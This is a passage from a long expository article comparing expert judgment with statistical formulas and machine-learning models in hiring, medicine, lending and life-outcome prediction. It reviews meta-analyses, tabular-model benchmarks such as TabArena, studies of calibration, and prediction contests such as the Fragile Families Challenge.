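Here $r_{\text{model}}$ is the imitation's correlation with the outcome, and $R_e$ is the best possible weighted sum's correlation with the outcome. $R_s$ is the judge's correlation with the imitation, which measures the judge's consistency. C is the correlation between the part of the judge's predictions that the imitation doesn't explain and the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum doesn't explain. It measures any insight the judge has that the imitation fails to capture.

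Suppose the imitation correlates 0.50 with the outcome, the best formula correlates 0.60, and the judge is fairly consistent, with an $R_s$ of 0.80. If C is zero, the judge's correlation with the outcome is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. In that case the judge's departures from the usual weights are noise, perhaps from tiredness or a vivid detail in the file. To match the imitation, the judge needs a C of about 0.21. Kuncel and colleagues cite an earlier review of lens-model studies in which C was typically zero or very small.

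Dawes doubted that a model of an expert's judgments works by keeping the expert's wisdom and leaving out the noise, because random weights did about as well on average as the experts' own weights. The experts' models clearly beat random weights only for the ellipses, and did worse in all three student comparisons. The experts' main contribution to the weights seems to have been knowing whether a higher or lower value of each predictor was better.

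Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right on average and their models 72%. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the models beat their officers. A weighted sum needs properly prepared inputs to work well. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

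Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease evaluated doctors' observations separately from their overall judgments. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, and in some cases higher severity ratings went with longer survival. A regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, since its weights were set using the survival times, while the doctors were rating severity. Even so, the doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

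Denver used the same division of labor in the 1970s, when its police department wanted a new handgun bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these goals, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped an attacker more reliably than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council adopted it. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some rival, so any sensible weights would have chosen one of those eight.

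### The count of 136 studies

Individual studies like Oregon's are too small to establish much, so Grove and colleagues searched for every comparison about health or human behavior published in English since the 1920s. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The clinicians ranged from novices to senior medical specialists. In most studies they had more information than the formula, including everything it used, and the formula never had more than they did.

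Grove and Meehl count a study as favoring one side if the difference in accuracy is at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of cases right, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favored the clinicians. The full report, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis, so the count of 64 to 8 is the result most favorable to formulas.

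The 8 exceptions had no field or type of expert in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. They would prefer the formula in the 64 ties because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

These totals support mechanical prediction in general but simple models only in part, because "mechanical" covered everything from a single cut-off to pattern-recognition programs. Formulas in which one variable changes the effect of another beat simpler ones on average, but almost all of that advantage came from one large study of a personality test. Without that study, the difference was about 2 percentage points. Fitted weighted sums did best. Plain sums of raw scores did less well, but they do not first put the predictors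 on a common scale.

### Hiring and admissions

Kuncel and colleagues restricted their review to jobs and education, where the experts knew the organization well and often had extra information about the applicants. They combined 25 samples from 17 studies:

| Outcome | Experts | Formula with the best weights | Formula with estimated weights, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
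| Career advancement | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Fitting weights to a small sample overstates how accurate a formula will be on new cases, and the two formula columns correct for this in different ways. An employer who estimates the weights once and applies them to the next applicants should expect the results in the last column. Refining the weights as data accumulate will move the results toward those in the middle column. The formula's lead in predicting job performance is large in both columns, but under the stricter correction it disappears for career advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades.

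Several figures in the table are based on little data. The training figures come from two samples, and the experts' figure for other academic outcomes comes from 161 students, including the 23 from Oregon. Those 161 also include 38 graduate students whose success the faculty predicted far better than the formula did (0.74 versus 0.54).

A selection process is meant to raise the share of hires who turn out to be acceptable. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that, for an employer who hires 30% of applicants, this increase is about a quarter smaller when experts combine the information about applicants than when a formula does.

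### Medical diagnosis

The best evidence in favor of experts comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies that compared doctors' judgment with a rule on the same patients for the same condition, such as a blood clot, a broken ankle or appendicitis. The search ended in March 2013 and produced 46 comparisons.

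They scored each method on two things. One was the share of patients it cleared, meaning that it classified them as not having the disease, which spares people further tests. The other was the share of cleared patients who had the disease after all. In 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%), the rule and the doctors missed similar shares. Sorting all 46 by both measures gives a fuller picture:

| | Rule cleared more patients | About the same | Rule cleared fewer |
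|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule missed a smaller share** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Similar shares missed** | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| **Rule missed a larger share** | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The rule did better on one measure without doing worse on the other in 9 comparisons, and the doctors did so in 16. Another 17 were ties, and in the other 4 the rule did better on one measure and the doctors on the other.

Sanders and colleagues think that differing thresholds explain most of the differences between doctors and rules. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67%, and 3.0% of those had a clot. A rule designed for caution cleared only 24%, and 1.3% of those had one. The rule missed fewer clots by sending many more patients for tests, so neither result is simply more accurate. But thresholds can't explain every case in which a rule did worse. Among 405 outpatients with a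 suspected clot in the leg, doctors and the Wells score, a standard checklist, cleared almost the same number. Of the patients the doctors cleared, 19% had a clot, compared with 32% of those the score cleared.

"Similar" also covers some large differences in small studies. Among 80 children with injured ankles or feet, doctors missed 6 of 17 fractures and the Ottawa ankle rules missed none, yet the comparison counts as similar because the numbers are so small. (The rules cleared only 24% of the children, and the doctors 68%.)

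Doctors might do better here than parole boards or admissions committees for several reasons. In 33 of the 46 comparisons they had filled in a structured form, often with the same items as the rule. Because a form makes a doctor check every item, they may have had part of the rule's benefit without using its score. Diagnosis also concerns something already present in the patient's body, which an examination may reveal in ways that no checklist records, whereas success on parole depends on events that haven't happened yet. Finally, doctors often find out within days whether they were right, while an admissions committee waits years and never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

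Some evidence from intensive care suggests that experience helps physicians predict survival. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compares four types of physician and reports that all were reasonably well calibrated and that the most experienced did best. Grove and Meehl, however, found that experience made little or no difference across their whole collection of studies.

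The diagnostic studies have serious weaknesses, which don't all favor the same side. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. Researchers often calculated the rule's score afterwards, possibly knowing the diagnosis, which would help the rule. In some studies of ankles and sore throats, the doctors knew that every patient would get an x-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they could write "no test needed" without risk. They may be far more cautious in ordinary practice. In a French randomized trial comparing the Ottawa ankle rules with physicians' own decisions, 79% of patients got x-rays under the rules and 99.6% without them.

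The two reviews also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Grove and Meehl found ties in nearly half their studies and counted them in the formula's favor because it is cheaper. Sanders and colleagues also found many ties, but concluded that rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". A hospital that already employs a doctor to examine the patient saves little by letting the rule decide, so a tie is a weaker argument for using the rule in diagnosis than in parole decisions.

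### Extra information and the broken leg

The experts in these studies usually knew things the formula didn't, as experts often object, but this seldom helped them predict more accurately than the formula. Sarbin's counselors had an interview and a thick file, yet their predictions were no more accurate than those of a formula that used two numbers. Grove and Meehl add that a formula can use most of what a person notices, because anything someone can write down can become an input, including a nurse's note that a patient is "uncooperative".

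The harder version of the objection, which Meehl himself raised in 1954, concerns a rare fact that settles the matter but that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody should trust the formula in this case, and no sensible researcher would have included hip casts as a variable. Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, so together they might affect a good number of people.

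Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and the expert departs from the formula in a share d of cases and is right in a share q of those. In all other cases the two agree, so the expert's overall accuracy exceeds the formula's by

$$d\,(2q-1),$$

which is positive only if the expert is right in more than half of the departures. Say that in 100 cases the formula gets 70 right, the expert gets 65, and they disagree on 25. The expert must then have been right in only 10 of the 25. Since experts seldom beat formulas overall, their departures can't be right more often than not.

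This argument applies to the departures as a group, though some of them may be good. Of those 25, perhaps 5 involve a real broken leg, and the expert gets 4 of them right. The other 20 come from inconsistent weighting, and the expert gets 6 right. Someone who followed the formula except in the 5 special cases would be right 73 times in 100, better than either the formula or the expert. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it. They would let experts overrule a formula, but only with a high threshold. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed is much less certain than a hip cast, both as an observation and as a basis for predicting what the person will do.

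In five of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, doctors had a rule's score and were free to overrule it. This freedom helped in two comparisons and hurt in two, and the fifth was a tie, though the evidence has a good deal of possible bias. In a study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, surgeons with the score missed no cases, while 4.6% of the patients whom the score alone would have cleared had appendicitis. Doctors with a score also did better than the score alone in one comparison on lung clots. For suspected leg clots in primary care, the score alone did better. It would have cleared 50% of patients, while doctors with the score cleared 21%, and in both groups 1.4% of the cleared patients had a clot. The score alone also did better for neck injuries. Trials of models in use could test whether people can learn to overrule only when it helps.

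### Better experts

A university vice-president told Dawes that the research only proved he had used poor judges. This is a fair complaint about the Illinois grades, where the judges were students, but a weaker one about the studies of professionals. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who judged neurosis and psychosis, only 5 beat equal weights and none beat the fitted formula. Of Libby's 43 loan officers, 9 beat the ratio of assets to liabilities alone.

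Those few winners may be more skilled, or they may have been lucky. Even among many judges of equal skill, somebody comes first, so a researcher would have to test the winner on new cases to tell the difference. Grove and Meehl demand the same of any clinician who claims to be an exception. An institution that believes it has unusually good experts can record their predictions and check them against what happened, which takes little work because the experts already make the predictions. The intensive care findings suggest that some medical teams might pass such a test.

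### Treating people as numbers

Dawes overheard a young woman complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a psychology department to reject her on numbers alone, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. College grades reflect more than three years of work under many teachers, and a half-hour conversation is a poor substitute. If the department admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score who may have an equal talent that nobody looked for. Dawes thought it unethical to prefer one's own judgment without evidence that it predicts better.

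A related objection is that statistics describe groups, while each person is unique. Grove and Meehl respond with a hypothetical game of Russian roulette, in which a prisoner must choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and another with five. The prisoner will play only once, so there is no group to average over, but anyone who wanted to live would choose the first. They also distinguish how a decision is made from how it is delivered, since a doctor who prescribes penicillin because trials favor it can still be kind to the patient.

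These replies are a good answer to the claim that judgment is fairer because it feels more personal. They are less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the department rejected her, or to point out a mistake in her file. Accuracy alone doesn't let her do either, and by Dawes's ethical test an opaque model should make the decision if it predicts better than his formula. His argument didn't depend on the formula being simple, but it only added three numbers, so a rejected applicant who had the formula and her own file could have checked the result herself.

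## Benchmarks of simple and complex models on tabular data

A formula that predicts better than an admissions committee may still predict worse than a boosted-tree model trained on the same files. Researchers compare simple and complex models by training many methods on the same datasets and scoring each on cases held out from training. In benchmarks until about 2019, simple models mostly scored close to complex ones. The newest opaque models have a clearer advantage, although rankings overstate its size.

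### The case for simple models up to 2019

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Robert Holte, 1993) tested a program that used only the one column that best predicted the outcome. On most of 16 datasets then popular with researchers, its rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than full decision trees.

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand measured how much of the possible improvement a simple method captures. Suppose that always guessing the most common answer is wrong 40% of the time, a weighted sum 13%, and the best known method 10%. The weighted sum captures 27 of the 30 points, or 90% of the improvement. On each of ten datasets, Hand found that a type of weighted sum dating from 1936 captured more than 80%. He argued that the rest might disappear in practice because the people a model scores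 next year differ from those in the sample, some records are wrong, and the definition of the outcome is often partly arbitrary. Any of these could matter more than the last few points of error.

In medicine, *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning and logistic regression had the same AUC on average. Machine learning had a higher average AUC only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias.

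Rudin argued in the same period that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, provided that the columns are meaningful and well prepared. Rudin also argued that a readable model helps an analyst notice and correct problems in the data and then fit a better model, so readability can raise accuracy over the course of a project. Benchmarks can't test this, because every method has to use the same prepared columns.

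Many datasets used in such comparisons are poor. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They excluded duplicates, images converted into tables, tables generated from a formula, and data with leaks, where a column gives away the answer. In the largest earlier benchmark, 39 of the 300 datasets met their standards. Bad data can wrongly favor either simple or complex models. For example, a leak can make a one-column rule look highly accurate.

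### Tabular foundation models take the lead

In June 2025 Erickson and colleagues used the 51 datasets to launch TabArena, a public leaderboard that they keep up to date. Boosted trees were still strong contenders then, but neural networks equaled or beat them after heavy tuning, and tabular foundation models did best on small tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from October 2026, when foundation models held the top 19 of 99 places.

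TabAbax, which ranked 11th, is a fairly typical example. Its developers trained it on artificial tables. For each table, their software generated a random network of causes and effects, calculated the columns from it, and hid the outcome in some rows. The model had to predict the hidden outcomes using the rows whose outcomes were visible. After a very large number of these exercises, the developers froze the model's 29 million weights. A lender can now give the model a table of past loans with known outcomes, add a new application as an unfinished row, and get a forecast immediately.

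This design makes auditing harder. A boosted-tree model stores what it learned from past loans in its trees, so an outsider with the model file and an applicant's data can recompute that applicant's score. A foundation model's forecast depends on the past loans themselves, so the outsider would also need the records of all the other borrowers in the table, which a lender usually can't hand over.

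### Winning often and winning by a lot

TabArena ranks its entries by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Each dataset is a set of matches, and the method with the smaller error wins. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, A should beat B on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The scale is set so that a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings is rated 1,000.

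Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. If model A beats model B by 0.001 AUC on nine of ten datasets and loses by 0.05 on the tenth, A would lead by about 380 Elo points, although B has the higher average AUC.

Cheng and colleagues also measure the size of the gaps between models. For each dataset, they calculate the share of a given model's error that switching to the method with the lowest error would have removed. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The table shows the best model of each of four types. "Classification" means predicting a category, such as default or repayment, and "regression" means predicting a quantity, such as a price.

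| Model | Place | Elo | Error the best method would remove, all 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1,957 | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 25 | 1,411 | 17% | 19% | 11% |
| EBM | 58 | 1,254 | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Linear model | 94 | 988 | 34% | 32% | 39% |

By the Elo formula, Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on 98 datasets in 100, and LightGBM should beat it on 71. If the classification column applied exactly to a yes-or-no problem on which the EBM has an AUC of 0.85, the linear model would have an AUC of about 0.83, LightGBM 0.855 and Kumo-Tabular 0.875. This conversion is rough, since the column averages over different datasets and measures of error. The 33 places between the EBM and boosted trees amount to a difference in AUC of about 0.005. If boosted trees were still the best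 opaque models, Rudin's claim would hold up well here, at least for additive models, but foundation models have made the gap between the EBM and the best opaque model about five times as wide.

The TabArena leaderboard is an imperfect test of readable models. It includes no short points scores or small decision trees. It normally trains eight copies of a model such as the EBM on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. The best entries also average over several settings, so nobody could read them as they stand. The standard EBM software also adds terms for some pairs of predictors. A single EBM with a few plain curves would probably score somewhat lower.

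The linear model's results depend heavily on the type of outcome. Its rating was 1,070 in classification, better than the default random forest, but only 435 in regression. One reason may be that a linear model that gets the shape of a relationship wrong can still rank people in roughly the right order, and the AUC measures only that order. In regression, each predicted value has to be accurate. Most of the disputed decisions depend on predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone will default, reoffend or deteriorate, and simple models do better at this than at predicting quantities.

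### Fourteen tests on loan defaults

TabArena mixes problems from many fields. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison for a single high-stakes decision. It tested how well 33 methods predicted loan defaults on 14 datasets, which ranged from about 1,000 borrowers to more than 300,000. The methods included logistic regression, which is still a standard reference model in the industry. A foundation model called TabPFN-3 performed best overall, and CatBoost was the strongest boosted-tree program.

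TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets and a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13. The average AUC was 0.764 for TabPFN-3, 0.750 for CatBoost and 0.715 for logistic regression.

Hand's way of counting makes the same result look better for the simple model. TabPFN-3 improved on the 0.5 of pure guessing by 0.264 and logistic regression by 0.215, which is 81% as much. That is about the bottom of the range that Hand found in 2006, after 20 more years of work on the complex side. (Hand used error rates instead of AUC, so the figures are only loosely comparable.)

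Counting wins makes the gap between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost look much larger than comparing their average AUCs does. Each dataset was split into five parts for testing, which gave 70 comparisons. TabPFN-3 came first in 25 of them and CatBoost in 4. Yet their average AUCs differ by only 0.014, and Baesens and colleagues estimate a 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent, meaning within 0.01 of each other. They estimate an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression by more than 0.01.

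They also varied the amount of data. In one experiment they cut nine large datasets down to small samples. In another they removed defaulters from six datasets until defaults were very rare:

| Data | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets at full size | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Nine datasets cut to 750 loans each | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Six datasets with 15% defaults | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
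| The same six with 0.25% defaults | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Boosted trees had little advantage over logistic regression with 750 loans, and did worse when 1 loan in 400 defaulted. This fits the mathematics of small samples. TabPFN-3 partly makes up for the shortage of data with what it learned from artificial tables in training. Even so, its lead over logistic regression on the same six datasets fell from 0.067 to 0.029 as defaults became rare. A lender with a new product and few defaults therefore loses less predictive performance by using logistic regression, but still loses some.

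The 14 out of 14 result is hard to dismiss as luck, and it shows that plain logistic regression is not, in general, as accurate as the best opaque model. It doesn't show how a well-made readable model would perform. None of the 33 methods was an EBM or another additive model with curves. The logistic regression gave each numerical column a single weight, whereas lenders' scorecards usually divide such columns into bands and so can fit a curved relationship. Where a dataset had more than 99 columns, Baesens and colleagues also compressed them into at most 99 mixtures of the originals before applying any method. A logistic regression on those mixtures is unreadable, and an analyst who wanted a readable model would have chosen a few good columns instead.

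Linear models again fell further behind when they had to predict a quantity, in this case how much of a defaulted loan the lender would lose. On seven datasets, TabPFN-3 accounted for 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost for 49% and linear regression for 34%.

### Curves or interactions

An opaque model can beat a weighted sum by fitting curved relationships between predictors and the outcome, which an additive model can also do, or by using interactions between predictors, which a sum of single-predictor curves can't represent. In the AUC illustration above, the EBM closed a little under half of the gap between the linear model and Kumo-Tabular, mostly by fitting curves.

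If an opaque model's inputs are independent, it is easy to calculate how much of the variance in its predictions an additive summary can reproduce. Suppose a model calculates $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ from two independent standard scores. The three terms contribute 4, 1 and 1 to the variance of its predictions, so the best additive summary reproduces 5/6 of it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove that with independent inputs, plotting the model's average prediction against each input and adding up the curves gives this best summary. With correlated inputs, the sum may not be the best summary. On 13 real datasets, nearly half of the additive summaries that they built in other ways from post-hoc explanations came closer to the opaque model than this sum did.

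Income, age and debt are correlated in almost any data on borrowers, so a lender can't use this calculation to work out how much worse an additive model would perform. The calculation also measures how closely the summary matches the opaque model, and some of what the summary misses may be noise. A lender can test this more directly by fitting an additive model to its own data and comparing it with the opaque model on new cases.

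### Are the probabilities any better?

The comparisons so far have mostly been about ranking, but Baesens and colleagues also checked whether the models predicted the right number of defaults, and on this measure the models came out in a different order. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would be 142 defaults the lender hadn't planned for. CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points, and logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. Errors on individual datasets could be larger, since errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages.

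The bias matters little to a lender who only wants to reject the riskiest tenth of applicants, but it matters a lot to a bank calculating how much capital to hold against losses. Banks normally correct the level of predicted risk in a separate step. TabPFN-3 still scored best on measures that combine ranking and calibration, so its probabilities were more useful overall.

Calibration is hard to measure well on real data because we know only whether the event happened, not the person's true risk. To avoid this problem, Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan in October 2026, before the main run, including the rules for calling one model better than another. The study compared three foundation models with a penalized logistic regression, which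 keeps the weights from becoming extreme when few patients have the event.

The 48 main scenarios had between 200 and 3,000 patients, eight predictors, and event rates of 3%, 10% or 30%. In some, the true risk depended on a weighted sum of the predictors, and in others it involved curves or interactions that the logistic regression could not represent. One of the measures was the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.75 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of about 10%, and those with a predicted risk of 95% would have a true risk of about 90%.

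On this measure, each foundation model matched the logistic regression in 36 or 37 of the 48 scenarios. Each did better in 4, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, which means about six events to learn from. The other scenarios were inconclusive. Ebrahim had set wide margins for a match, so in 17 of the 48 scenarios even a perfect model that used the true risks would have counted as only matching the logistic regression.

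Both kinds of model often fell short in absolute terms. Ebrahim called a model acceptable if its average risk, its slope and a related measure were all close to the truth. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, logistic regression and two foundation models, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2, produced an acceptable model in 63% to 83% of samples. With an event rate of 3%, they did so in only 35% to 50%.

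The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did much worse, and much of the reason seems to be a setting that its developers leave at 0.9 by default, which makes every prediction slightly more extreme. At an event rate of 10% and with 3,000 patients, 8% to 13% of samples gave an acceptable model. When Ebrahim changed the setting to 1.0, the share rose to between 62% and 71%. Few hospitals would think to check such a setting, and they couldn't have found the problem from the model's ranking of patients, which the setting barely affects.

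Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with up to 30 predictors, and the foundation models did better in these. In 25% to 38% of them, a foundation model's predicted risks were closer to the true risks than the logistic regression's by more than a percentage point on average, and in none were they further away by that much. Most of the scenarios where the foundation models did better by this margin had small samples and many predictors, so the main scenarios, with their eight predictors, may have suited the logistic regression. Together, the results suggest that foundation models are about as well calibrated as a careful logistic regression when data are plentiful, and better calibrated when there are few patients and many predictors, provided that their settings are right.

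Additive models also need enough data to fit their curves. With 200 patients, an additive model with a smooth curve for each continuous predictor was the worst calibrated method in the main scenarios, well behind the penalized logistic regression.

### How much the choice among readable models matters

Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the choice of method matters a good deal when predicting quantities and much less when predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

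EBMs ranked first on the 137 regression datasets, but their scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. Linear models ranked near the bottom. The gaps were fairly predictable. Linear models did worse when the relationship was far from a straight line, and all the methods did about equally well when a single column was strongly related to the outcome. Relative to the other methods, symbolic regression did best on small samples and worse on large ones, perhaps because the selection procedure kept its equations too short.

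Across the 79 classification datasets, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly. The other models, including logistic regression and small decision trees, overlapped so much that no stable order emerged. Billa and colleagues couldn't predict which model would do best from the size of the dataset, the balance of outcomes and several measures of difficulty. They repeated the comparison with a measure that scores probabilities, in case the first measure was too coarse, and got the same result.

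For a yes-or-no outcome, a hospital or court can try several readable models on its own data and will often be able to choose the one that staff and outsiders find easiest to check. It should be more careful about settling for a weighted sum when predicting a quantity, such as days in intensive care. Billa and colleagues tested no opaque models, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. They also removed rows with missing values and discarded datasets that would have lost more than half of their rows. Hospital records are seldom so complete, and a model that handles missing values badly might do worse on them.

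### Changing populations, bad labels and small gains

Most benchmarks draw the test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, but a model in use has to predict outcomes for next year's patients, or for those of another hospital. TabArena excluded data that change over time or come in groups. It also excluded prediction tasks that raised obvious ethical concerns, which may have removed some of the most contested high-stakes decisions.

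A newer collection, BeyondArena, whose results Cheng and colleagues also print, has 142 datasets and includes some tests on data from later periods and new groups. Foundation models still lead. The top one has an Elo rating of 1,429 and the best linear model 908, so the foundation model should beat the linear one on about 95 datasets in 100, compared with more than 99 on TabArena. Hand's worry that a complex model's lead would disappear once conditions changed has not come true, at least on average. The lead looks smaller than on TabArena, but changing conditions may not be the reason, because the two collections differ in many other ways.

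Hand was more clearly right that a change in the population can matter far more than the choice of model. Using data from a large stroke trial, Ebrahim trained the models on patients of whom 80% died or became dependent on others, then applied them to patients of whom 55% did. Every model's predicted risks were wrong by 20 to 22 percentage points on average, and TabPFN-3.5 and the logistic regression differed by less than 1 point. Adjusting the predictions with data on 500 local patients cut the error to about 2 points. With data on only 100, the correction was less effective, and in the simulations it often did harm. A hospital will probably gain more from collecting those 500 outcomes than from choosing between the two models.

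Benchmarks also score models against recorded outcomes as if those were the truth. Suppose a lender's branches in one region phone customers as soon as they miss a payment, so fewer customers there default. A flexible model may learn that people in that region are less likely to default, and it will have a higher AUC on held-back data from the same years. If the branches stop phoning, the advantage will vanish. A reader of a points score could at least see that region counted for several points and ask why. A benchmark made from lenders' files also can't measure how well models predict defaults among the applicants those lenders rejected.

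Foundation models have their own weakness with noisy data. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables in which the outcome is too hard to predict, and they acknowledge that this may hurt the model on real data with a weak signal and a lot of noise. They also warn that wrong labels in the table of past cases can degrade its forecasts without warning. Data about people's futures are often noisy in this way. Results on the 14 loan datasets suggest that the noise doesn't make these models useless, but leaderboard results on cleaner data may overstate what they can do.

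Finally, a lender can't tell from a difference in AUC how many decisions would change. If it rejects only the riskiest 5% of applicants, a new model whose only improvement is to rank the safest half more accurately will have a higher AUC, but the lender will reject the same people.

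## Contests and reanalyses in predicting people's lives

A research team that compares its own models can bias the result without meaning to. It may spend months tuning the model it invented and only an afternoon on the logistic regression. It also chooses the dataset, the measure of error and the test cases. If it tries 20 equally good models on a few hundred test cases, the best will probably score a few points above the average by chance, and the team will write its paper about that model.

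A contest takes most of these choices away from the competitors. The organizer picks the outcome and the measure, gives every team the same data, and withholds some people's outcomes until the end so that no team can tune its model to them. Each team tries to get the best predictions it can from its preferred method. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) argue that overfitting can't explain good predictions in such a contest, and one team's lack of skill can't explain bad ones. A contest still covers only one dataset and a few months' work.

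### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik and colleagues ran their contest in 2017, using data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9 through interviews, tests and home visits. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes measured at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

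The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of giving every family the average}},$$

so 0 means no better than the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Since the typical error is the square root of the squared error, an R² of 0.2 reduces it by only about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 by 2.5%.

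The organizers also entered a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. This regression was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. A welfare agency probably couldn't use it as it stands because it includes race, but anyone who reads the list of inputs can see that problem.

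The entries' predictions were closer to one another than the best entry's were to the actual outcomes, and averaging them hardly helped. This agreement is only weak evidence against the worry that equally accurate models give the same person different results, because models agree easily when they all predict something near the average. For example, only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, and the teams' errors were small for families who kept their homes and large for those who lost them.

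### Too little data, the wrong data, or luck

Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. Poor methods are a less likely explanation, because many teams tried and got similar results. But the teams had only about 2,100 families with known outcomes to learn from, and six times as many variables, which makes accurate prediction hard for any flexible model.

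A later Dutch contest, PreFer, had far more data. As Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, report, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some worked with a detailed survey and others with government registers covering the whole population. The organizers scored the entries by

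$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where P is the share of flagged people who had a child and R is the share of people who had a child whom the model flagged. For the best register model, P was 55% and R was 64%. Out of 1,000 people, of whom 150 had a child, it would flag about 175, and 79 of those flags would be wrong.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | 987 | About 4 million |
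| Best model (boosted trees in both) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Large neural networks | – | 0.57 |
| Regression on stated plans to have children | 0.64 | – |
| Regression on a few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

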